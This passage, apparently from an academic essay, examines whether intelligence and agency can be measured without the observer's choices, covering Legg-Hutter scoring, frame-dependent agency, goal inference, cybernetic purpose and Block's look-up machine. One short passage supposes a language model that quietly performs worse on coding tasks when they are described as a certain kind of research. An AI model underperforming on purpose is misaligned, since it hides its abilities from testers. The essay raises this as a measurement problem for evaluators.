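Part of this dispute is about whether there is one thing to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two camps. Intelligence realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all sorts of systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to its own setting, that can't be ranked on a common scale.

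Realists and pluralists interpret the same results differently. When larger models improve steadily at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see programs getting better at particular benchmarks. When a model fails at planning, realists see an engineering problem, while pluralists see evidence that it works in a fundamentally different way from us. Some of these interpretations can be tested. If a pluralist says a failure is fundamental and the next model doesn't have it, the pluralist was wrong about that failure, though perhaps not about intelligence in general.

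Realists can combine results into one score. A well-known formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Oldenburg and colleagues give as an example, is

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is how well a system π does in an environment μ, w(μ) is the weight given to that environment, and Σ adds up the weighted results across all environments. The choice of weights can decide which system comes first. Suppose one robot scores 90 at chess and 20 at cooking, while another scores 50 at both. The first has the higher weighted average if chess counts for more than three sevenths of the total, and the second does if it counts for less.

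The ranking then depends on the weights, as we would expect on the relational reading, but the scores at chess and cooking don't. Some rankings don't depend on the weights either, since a robot that beats another at every task will rank higher whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. Pluralists who refuse all comparisons therefore go too far. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the word stops being useful.

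All these tests assume that the system is trying. Suppose a language model completes 60% of coding tasks when the tester describes them as one kind of research, but only 40% of matching tasks when she describes them as another kind. Suppose also that nothing in its answers shows it could have done better.

A tester who used only the second description would underestimate what the model could do by a third, and a broader idea of intelligence wouldn't help her. Teachers know that a bright pupil may do badly in a subject she objects to, and can compare her marks across subjects. Testers can make a similar comparison by describing a task in different ways, but they first have to suspect that the description matters.

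## Whether agency can be measured without the observer's choices

A tester who describes the same coding task in two ways may get two different scores. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices like hers. They hold that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward.

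### Four conditions and four choices

Adapting a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, Abel and colleagues define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal.

Each condition requires the observer to make a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, but an observer has to decide which causes to consider before saying so. She also needs a principle for excluding trivial goals, since one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, she has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

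Abel and colleagues use the thermostat as their example. Two frames that differ in only one choice are enough to reverse the verdict:

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, dial and switch | The same |
| Source of action | Whatever moves the switch | The same |
| Goal | A temperature to which the room returns after a disturbance | The same |
| Adaptation | Any change in output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule that links input to output |
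| Is the thermostat an agent? | Yes | No |

The thermostat adapts in the first frame because it starts the furnace when the room cools, but not in the second, because it follows the same rule in January as in June. Observers who use different frames can agree that the thermostat's output changes and its rule doesn't, and differ only over which fact matters for agency.

The boundary is a slightly different case, because someone who moves it is arguably talking about a different system. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, call their account "perspectival" partly because both an ant and an anthill can be agents. But a person who studies the ant doesn't contradict a person who studies the anthill, just as someone who weighs a full suitcase doesn't contradict someone who weighs it empty. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary might be special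 in this way, and say their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

The paper offers a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. Its claims about the separate conditions are also more limited than its title suggests. For example, it says that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, so some systems could still be judged the same way in every frame worth using.

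### Finding agents by experiment

For the second condition, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become poorer. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

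Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that experimenters change the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time. The two chances swap, and the mouse does better by choosing left. A mouse that learns about the new ice and switches to left is an agent by this definition. A clockwork mouse that always chooses right isn't, although it got just as much cheese on the old ice.

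Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they deliver the cheese regardless of where the mouse is, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the furnace with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. This third frame is as strict about adaptation as the second one above but has a wider boundary, and the system within that boundary again counts as an agent.

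The results also depend on which variables the experimenters record. If they don't record the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues say that a choice of variables represents a frame, and that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on that frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on an arbitrary choice.

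That conclusion is too strong for the mouse example, because experimenters who leave out the cheese will discover the omission when they move it and the mouse's supposed goal moves too. A better example is a learning program with two parts, a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" that uses those estimates to choose actions. With a detailed list of variables, the method finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser description with one agent as accurate. They reject a third description, which treats the critic as an agent but not the actor, because it would wrongly imply that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. So more than one description of a system can be right, even though some are wrong.

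### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

The third condition is difficult to meet because any behaviour fits many goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to work backwards from a system's behaviour to the reward it is maximising. They identified this problem, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which any behaviour maximises. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "silly" but notes that they are always available.

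Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a system wants if the system can make mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes any biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. This is true because the planner can ignore the reward.

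Suppose a chess player wins nearly every game. Her moves fit at least three descriptions. She may want to win and choose good moves, which is what we would ordinarily say. She may instead want to lose and always choose the worst moves for losing, or she may want nothing and just move the pieces as she does. Watching more games can't show which description is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every position.

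Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler descriptions doesn't exclude the odd ones. The player who wants to lose takes about as long to describe as the player who wants to win, because the two descriptions differ only in two signs. The description of the player who wants nothing may be even shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that she can't get from behaviour. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

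These results are less damaging to agency than they look. If the player is described as wanting nothing, the shortest description of her planner may well be a search for checkmate, and in that case the goal has only moved from the reward into the planner. If she is described as wanting to lose but choosing moves that work against that goal, she will still beat us. Under both descriptions her moves lead to checkmate from a wide range of positions, though each description gives this fact a different name.

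Added assumptions can also remove some of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about the best behaviour doesn't reveal the reward. They then offer a solution for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are partly random in a specified way. The observer still has to choose that assumption, but can check whether it suits a particular agent.

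### A universal score and the machine behind it

Observers' choices also affect the formula Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which aims for a concept of intelligence that applies to all kinds of systems. The formula adds up a system's results across environments, giving each environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

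But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a recipe can be shorter if the cook already knows what a roux is. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it matters a great deal for this formula.

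They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings none. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, every system that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and every system that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. On some reference machines, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

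Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. But nobody has found a general definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that one serious attempt failed. One could require that programs for an agreed machine be easy to translate for the new one, but then somebody has to choose the agreed machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the score depends almost entirely on simple environments, even though almost all environments are complicated.

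A robot that beats another at both chess and cooking ranks higher however the two tasks are weighted, but no system can beat another in every environment a computer could produce. Leike and Hutter proved that for any system, some environment rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. So someone has to choose a list of tasks before a ranking can be independent of the weights.

### Agent or device

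Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that the verdict depends on the observer and include her in the calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of hypothesis. A *device* responds to inputs according to a table, while an *agent* does whatever serves some goal. She starts out thinking that each is 50% likely, then watches what the system does and applies Bayes' rule:

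P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

They tried this with a triangle that moves around a simulated grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on what is in front of it and its last move. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible tables assigning a move to each situation. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best route. The approximate odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

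| What the triangle did | More likely | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The observer's starting point matters, but often not for long. If a sceptic initially gives the triangle a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent, its path to the magenta balloon will raise her estimate to about 49%. The path to the blue balloon would have raised it to about 99%. Orseau and colleagues say that the thermostat, by contrast, is "on the knife edge", because a rule and a goal describe it about equally simply. Since both also predict the same behaviour, watching it for forty winters will leave the sceptic's estimate at 1 in 1,000.

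In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If an observer assumes that agents always keep the same goal, the path favours a device by more than a trillion to 1. If she assumes that they can occasionally change goals, it favours an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. Two observers could therefore watch the same triangle and be almost certain of opposite verdicts. But the second observer is better placed, because she has a hypothesis that predicts the path far better than either of the first observer's. The first observer would have changed her mind if she had given goal-changing agents even one chance in a billion.

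Some of the choices are harder to defend in this way. If the possible devices include every computer program, some will pursue goals, and the agent hypothesis can never outscore the device hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time. They point out that this might make everything look like an agent, and propose a penalty for agents to compensate. The size of that penalty seems to depend on which answers people find sensible.

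### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Kenton and colleagues object that this sort of test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also say it can't work when a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, because there is too little behaviour to compress.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that works for a single choice. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. The observer first picks a goal. For each level of success at that goal, she constructs a model that achieves that level on average but is otherwise as random as possible. She then finds the model that best predicts the system and compares its predictions with random guesses.

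In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give an answer in units called nats:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

This is the uncertainty of a coin toss, ln 2, minus the uncertainty that remains about the mouse.

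| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always approaches it, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues say one could instead give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score.

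The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. A mouse that gets 80% of ten separate choices right scores 1.93, more than a mouse that makes one perfect choice. In a simulated grid, programs that pursued their target perfectly scored lower when the target was larger, since a larger target is easier to hit by luck. The score is always zero for a goal the system can't affect.

The score also depends heavily on which goals the observer allows. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its goal can be to do exactly what it does. Suppose an experimenter makes a room too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and compares a working thermostat with one that is stuck on. If the goal is 20 °C, the working thermostat scores 0.69 per choice and the stuck one scores zero. If she may choose any goal that concerns the temperature, the stuck one also scores 0.69, because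 its behaviour exactly fits the goal of making the room as hot as possible. An observer can attribute beliefs to Dennett's lectern in much the same way. Observers can avoid this problem by naming the goal before looking at the behaviour, or by testing the goal in new conditions.

### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no remedy will make the measure objective. They begin with a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. Next they add a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether this mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how someone sets up the model.

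The measure gives zero in the first case, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. They object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every mouse is as directed towards cheese as it could be. But a zero means only that this grid provides no evidence, and the sensible response is to use a grid that can. The black hole case is similar. If all that matters is ending up inside it, the mouse's choice makes no difference and the score is zero. If the model also includes which side the mouse enters from, the score can be higher, but it then measures a preference about sides.

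Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, protein or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat later. Each of these goals would produce the same dash across the grid. Experimenters can separate any two of them, for instance by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella or by feeding the mouse first, but there will always be more distinctions to test. There may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheddar specifically, just as there may be no fact about whether someone who asks for "a coffee" wants it in a blue cup. There could still be a fact about whether the mouse is after food.

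Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers inside it. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks don't encode goals directly. However, the weights determine everything a network does, so anyone could identify its task by running it on some examples. The result shows that two ways of reading the weights failed.

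Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. MacDermott and colleagues make the milder claim that the score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals. The milder claim fits the examples better. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the mouse without cheese as possibly looking for cheese, which makes sense only if the mouse could have a goal that the measure misses.

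### Frame-dependent and arbitrary

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence altogether. They object in a footnote that it "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency could not be an objective feature of anything.

This doesn't follow, because the velocity of the woman on the train relative to the platform is as much a fact about her as her mass is. Similarly, it is a fact about the thermostat that it counts as an agent in the first frame and not in the second. Any observer who applied the same two frames would have to agree.

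Kagan and colleagues also have trouble avoiding frames. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems respond to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. A thermostat that switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C does need a little memory, because at 20 °C the heating may be on or off. Neither kind reaches Class III, so the confusion doesn't affect their conclusion that thermostats aren't agents. But a thermostat together with a householder who turns it down after a large gas bill presumably does reach Class III, so they have to choose a system's boundary before they can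 classify it.

Critics of Abel and colleagues have a better case against their repeated use of the word "arbitrary" for the choices that make up a frame. The word can mean that the system doesn't determine the choice, or that there is no reason to prefer one option to another. Abel and colleagues give good grounds for calling the choices arbitrary in the first sense, but few for the second. For example, statisticians who measure unemployment have to decide whether to count people who have stopped looking for work. The labour market doesn't determine which they should choose, but they can have good reasons for their decision, and they can still get the number wrong after making it.

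We also have reasons to prefer some frames of agency to others. Kenton and colleagues require variables that an experimenter can measure and change, and no variable may rule out a value of another by definition. *On the universality of cognitive tests* proposes a similar rule for the interface through which a system takes a test. The interface must not give away part of the solution or hide part of the problem, but it may present the task as a picture or as a string of letters. Humans do much better with the picture. A tester can therefore look for the fair interface that suits each system best, and the best score a system could get through any fair interface doesn't depend on which one she tried first.

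The purpose of the question often settles the remaining choices. Someone who wants to know whether the room will stay warm if she opens a window should count any useful change in output as adaptation. Someone who plans to replace the furnace with a cooler should count only changes in the rule, because the thermostat's fixed rule will not work with a cooler. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle, as Dennett's intentional stance implies.

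Agency still has no simple formula like the one that converts a velocity from one frame to another. Someone who knows only that a system is an agent in one frame can't work out whether it is an agent in another. She could work out both verdicts if she knew what the system would do in each of the relevant experiments. Those facts are the same in every frame, but the frame determines which of them the word "agent" sums up.

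### Verdicts that hold across frames

If every conceivable frame counts, probably no verdict holds in all of them. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem, from earlier work by some of them, implying that any way of behaving can count as either adaptive or fixed. Even a person might count as following one fixed rule that links everything she has experienced to what she does next. At the other extreme, a rock that rolls faster as the hill gets steeper counts as an agent in a frame that accepts any goal and any change in output.

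Some verdicts seem to hold across all reasonable frames, such as that a householder is an agent and a lump of granite isn't. But people may call a frame reasonable only because it gives these answers. To avoid this, they can justify the frame on other grounds, for example that it includes only goals named in advance and tests adaptation by changing the effects of the system's actions. The granite fails such tests and the householder passes them, whether the standard for adaptation is strict or lenient. If her furnace started cooling the house, she would notice and stop switching it on.

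Comparisons may be more stable than yes-or-no verdicts. The thermostat and the householder both adapt by the lenient standard, but only the householder does by the strict one, so the thermostat ranks higher under neither. An observer could rank the thermostat higher by counting only one goal, keeping a room within half a degree of 20 °C all night, since the householder will be asleep. But that goal is taken from the thermostat's job, so the comparison would be as unfair as a general intelligence test with questions only about one candidate's home town.

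Judgements of agency differ between reasonable frames mainly for borderline systems, such as thermostats and perhaps bacteria. An argument that relies on the thermostat will therefore make agency look more frame-dependent than it would in a random sample of rocks, dogs and people.

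## Why success at prediction and control may fall short of agency

Abel and colleagues left open how to choose a frame but suggested that predictive power might help. Levin goes further and claims that a system has agency to the degree that treating it as an agent improves an observer's prediction and control of it.

The claim that links success at prediction and control to agency has a weak version, that such success is evidence of agency, and a strong version, that agency consists in such success. Passing a driving test is evidence that someone can drive, but some bad drivers pass and some good ones fail. Winning a football match, by contrast, consists in scoring more goals than the other side, so no team can do that and lose. One clear case of success without agency, or of agency without success, would refute the strong version, while the weak version is compatible with many such cases.

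Levin's wording fits both the view that success at prediction and control is evidence of agency and the view that agency is nothing more than that success. He writes that experiments reveal where a system lies on the persuadability scale, which suggests that the system already had a place on it. But he also tells scientists to stop putting quotation marks around "knows" when they write about simple systems, because the only difference between knowing and "knowing" is how useful it is to include such terms in a model. If that is the only difference, the usefulness of the term can't be evidence of some further fact about whether the system knows.

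### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by behaviour alone, considering only how an object and its surroundings affect each other and ignoring how the object is built. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

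A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful by this definition, because it ends up at the ship. A clock isn't, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random, so the purpose isn't intrinsic to the gun.

The torpedo works by negative feedback: it corrects its course according to its remaining distance from the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim midway, but it has to detect the frog first.

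Rosenblueth and colleagues also used the idea to explain an illness. A machine that corrects its course too strongly will overshoot, then overshoot further in the other direction, and eventually miss. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. Treating a hand like a torpedo gave them a hypothesis about the brain, and Levin hopes to get the same sort of benefit from treating cells like animals.

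They were less clear about the observer's role. "May be interpreted" makes purpose sound like something an observer reads into behaviour, and they admitted that the phrase was vague. But they also called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They said that when we drink, we choose to drink but don't choose which muscles to contract. If so, people have purposes whether or not it helps anyone to say so, and the strong version is false, at least for people.

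### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. The 1943 paper counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a milestone behaves when a car goes past. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that any perfectly still object behaves in this sense whenever other things move around it.

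The milestone is easy to exclude because it supplies no energy and so isn't active. A candle is harder to exclude because it burns its own wax and reaches a final condition when it goes out. If it goes out at sunrise, it has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, and under the wording "may be interpreted", someone could still say that it was aiming for the dawn.

Taylor also thought it would be difficult to identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is to reach the ship because that is what the navy wants. But when the torpedo arrives, it is also correlated with its own destruction and with the ship's cook and paint.

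In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the 1943 paper. They gave the example of a car chasing a man, with either a human driver or a mechanism steering it. They argued that the same behaviour calls for the same analysis in both cases.

That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts evidence of purpose in a person but rejects the same evidence in a machine. It doesn't rule out the candle, but the requirement of feedback does. A candle carried west on an aeroplane, so that the sun rises later, will burn out in the dark, whereas the car will follow the man if he turns a corner. Feedback also narrows down the torpedo's goal, since the torpedo will hit the ship even if the cook has gone ashore.

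Much then depends on what counts as feedback. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) reports Ashby's observation that a pendulum has feedback if the word covers any two things that affect each other, because its position and momentum do. Practical engineers found this definition "somewhat mystical" and wanted to see an actual connection, such as a wire. Ashby thought the exact definition didn't matter, but it matters here because a pendulum comes to rest at the same lowest point wherever someone releases it. The 1943 definition excludes the pendulum only because whoever lifted it supplied the energy, which seems the wrong reason to exclude it.

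Taylor later proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, both in a broad sense. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This requirement excludes the candle and the pendulum. Whether it excludes the torpedo depends on whether the torpedo has a belief about where the ship is. Dennett would settle that by asking whether attributing such a belief to the torpedo helps us predict its behaviour. Someone who accepts Taylor's account of purpose can therefore still use prediction to find out which things have purposes.

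### Goals that don't exist

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem for the 1943 definition, which is that the thing being sought may not exist. Suppose a cat crouches beside a mousehole, but the mouse died last week. The cat can't reach any correlation with the mouse or receive signals from it. The same is true of the expeditions that searched for El Dorado. The 1943 definition therefore implies that the cat wasn't trying to catch a mouse and the explorers weren't trying to find El Dorado, though they obviously were.

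One solution is to locate the goal inside the system. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023) points out that a state nobody has yet brought about can't influence what happens now, whereas a person's idea of that state can. The explorers' idea of a golden city existed even though the city didn't. Similarly, if someone leaves the front door open all January, the room may never reach 20 °C, but the thermostat's dial will still be set to 20. This deals with Scheffler's problem, but it means defining purpose partly by what is inside the system.

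One can also stick to behaviour and include what the system would do in other circumstances, such as that the cat would pounce if an experimenter put a live mouse in the hole. An absent mouse is also no problem for an observer who takes the intentional stance, because she can credit the cat with a false belief that there is a mouse in the hole and correctly predict that it will wait. So Scheffler's problem defeats the 1943 definition but not the claim about prediction and control.

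### Success without agency

The cybernetician Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) adopts this view and treats a system's goal as the direction in which it moves under a variety of circumstances.

A broken thermostat shows the problem with this. Suppose it is stuck on, so the furnace never stops. The furnace supplies 6 kilowatts, and the house loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The temperature settles when the loss equals the supply, at 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 degrees above the outside temperature.

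| Temperature outside | House with a working thermostat set to 20 °C | House with a thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 5 °C | 20 °C | 35 °C |

When it is freezing outside, the second house ends up at 30 °C whether it starts at 10 or at 40, so 30 looks like a goal. On the coldest day, both houses are at 20 °C and both furnaces run continuously, so an observer can't tell them apart until the weather changes.

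Treating the broken thermostat as an agent doesn't improve anyone's predictions. The goal of keeping the house 30 degrees warmer than the street fits every row of the table, but so does "the furnace is always on", which doesn't involve a goal. The strong version therefore gives the right answer as long as observers compare the agent model with other models.

A ventriloquist's dummy is a better counterexample. The audience can predict it fairly well by treating it as a rude little boy who wants to embarrass the man holding him, and they have no better way to predict it by looking only at the dummy. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) describes a similar mistake in biology, crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the larger whole. Testing the dummy in a new situation exposes the mistake, because it stops being rude when the man leaves the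 room.

Ned Block's look-up machine passes that kind of test too. Its programmers have stored every typed conversation, lasting up to, say, an hour, in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

The machine can't exist. Even if the tester had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000^17, or 10^51, possible conversations after 17 remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But if the machine did exist, treating it as an agent would work very well. An observer could learn that it liked gardening and disliked its sister, and predict what it would say about both. She could change its stated opinions with good arguments but not with bad ones, and treating it as an agent would keep working for every new question. She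 would also have no efficient alternative, since nobody could search the table by hand. So the strong version implies that the machine is an agent, at least in conversation, and comparing rival models doesn't avoid this conclusion.

A defender can accept that result, or rule the machine out because it is impossible, as Proudfoot does for Turing's test. Ruling it out is reasonable on the weak version. If no such table can exist, a long, sensible conversation is still good evidence that something more than a table is producing it. Ruling it out is less reasonable on the strong version, because a claim about what agency consists in should also hold for imaginary cases.

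### Looking inside

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts two ways of finding out whether a system is an agent. In the behavioural approach, an observer asks whether the system seems to be acting, as a field biologist might on meeting a new species. In the architectural approach, the observer asks what sort of mechanism makes agency possible and whether the system has it, as a physiologist might. The 1943 paper drew much the same contrast between its own "behavioristic" method and a "functional" one.

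Wong finds faults in both behavioural and architectural tests of agency. Behavioural tests lead people to attribute too much agency, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with cardboard triangles. Architectural tests tend to favour familiar mechanisms, such as a central nervous system or a capacity to reason in language, although nobody has shown that other mechanisms can't support agency. But Wong argues that behaviour can't be enough, because if we discovered that a system had no plausible architectural basis for agency, we would surely withdraw the attribution, even if its behaviour had met strict criteria.

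Most people would do that on opening Block's machine, but it isn't obvious that they would be right, and Wong doesn't say what makes a basis plausible. Wong also quotes the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which says that an agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. A table is the most straightforward way to implement such a function, so Block's machine and the broken thermostat are both agents by the textbook's standard.

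A better reason for excluding the machine is that no part of it corresponds to a goal that its various replies serve. An observer can find this out by altering its parts. Turning the dial on a working thermostat changes what it will do in every kind of weather, but changing one entry in Block's table changes only one reply in one conversation. To give the machine a lasting dislike of gardening, someone would have to rewrite an astronomical number of entries. An architectural test can therefore be one more experiment, in which the observer intervenes on the system's parts as well as its surroundings, without any prejudice about brains or silicon.

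Later accounts of goals often combine the two approaches. *Teleonomy*, a history of the word biologists proposed to replace "teleology", reports that writers influenced by cybernetics commonly defined goal-directedness by behaviour, such as persistence and plasticity, and explained it by the system's organisation. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) similarly describes a goal as a state that a system can reach and keep despite disturbances, and says the system's architecture makes this possible. Block's machine has the behaviour but lacks the kind of organisation that normally explains it.

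### Agency without success

According to the strong version, someone is an agent only if treating them as one helps an observer. People who keep failing aren't much of a problem for this view. The patient with the glass of water never manages to drink, so an observer who predicts that he will drink is always wrong. But she can correctly predict that he will reach for the glass and be grateful for a straw.

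People who hide their aims are a harder problem for the strong version. A spy's colleagues may treat her as a loyal clerk and predict her working day perfectly, while being wrong about everything she cares about. She is still an agent. A defender of the strong version can answer that someone who knew her aims would predict her better than her colleagues do. This is a good answer, but it makes her agency depend on how well a suitably informed observer *would* predict her, and there may be no such observer.

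Some agents do best by being unpredictable. Briegel and Müller (2015) note in *A Chance for Attributable Agency* that an animal can gain an advantage over a predator if its escape is partly random. A fox that treats a hare as an agent can predict that the hare will try to get away, but not whether it will next turn left or right.

In a simple game, one player hides a coin under her hand, heads up or tails up, and the other guesses which. She wins £1 from him if he is wrong. If she chooses heads with probability p, someone who knows p can be right with probability p by guessing heads, or 1 − p by guessing tails. Her safest choice is p = 1/2, which makes her exactly as predictable as a tossed coin, so he gains less by treating her as an agent the better she plays.

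Now suppose that she wins £2 when he misses heads but still only £1 when he misses tails. If he always guesses heads, she wins 1 − p pounds a round on average, and if he always guesses tails, she wins 2p. She protects herself best by making these equal, so that

1 − p = 2p, and p = 1/3

Once the stakes change, a skilled player will start to choose heads a third of the time, while a tossed coin will still land heads half the time. A hundred rounds would usually be enough to tell them apart. An observer could not have identified the agent by watching the original game, however long it went on, but she was just as much an agent then.

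Wong also mentions mental actions, such as deliberately thinking a problem through. Someone who lies on a sofa for an hour working out a proof is doing something, but treating her as an agent hardly helps anyone predict that she will stay on the sofa. An observer could find out what she was doing by asking her, but she would still have done it if nobody asked and she later forgot.

### If brain control were cheap

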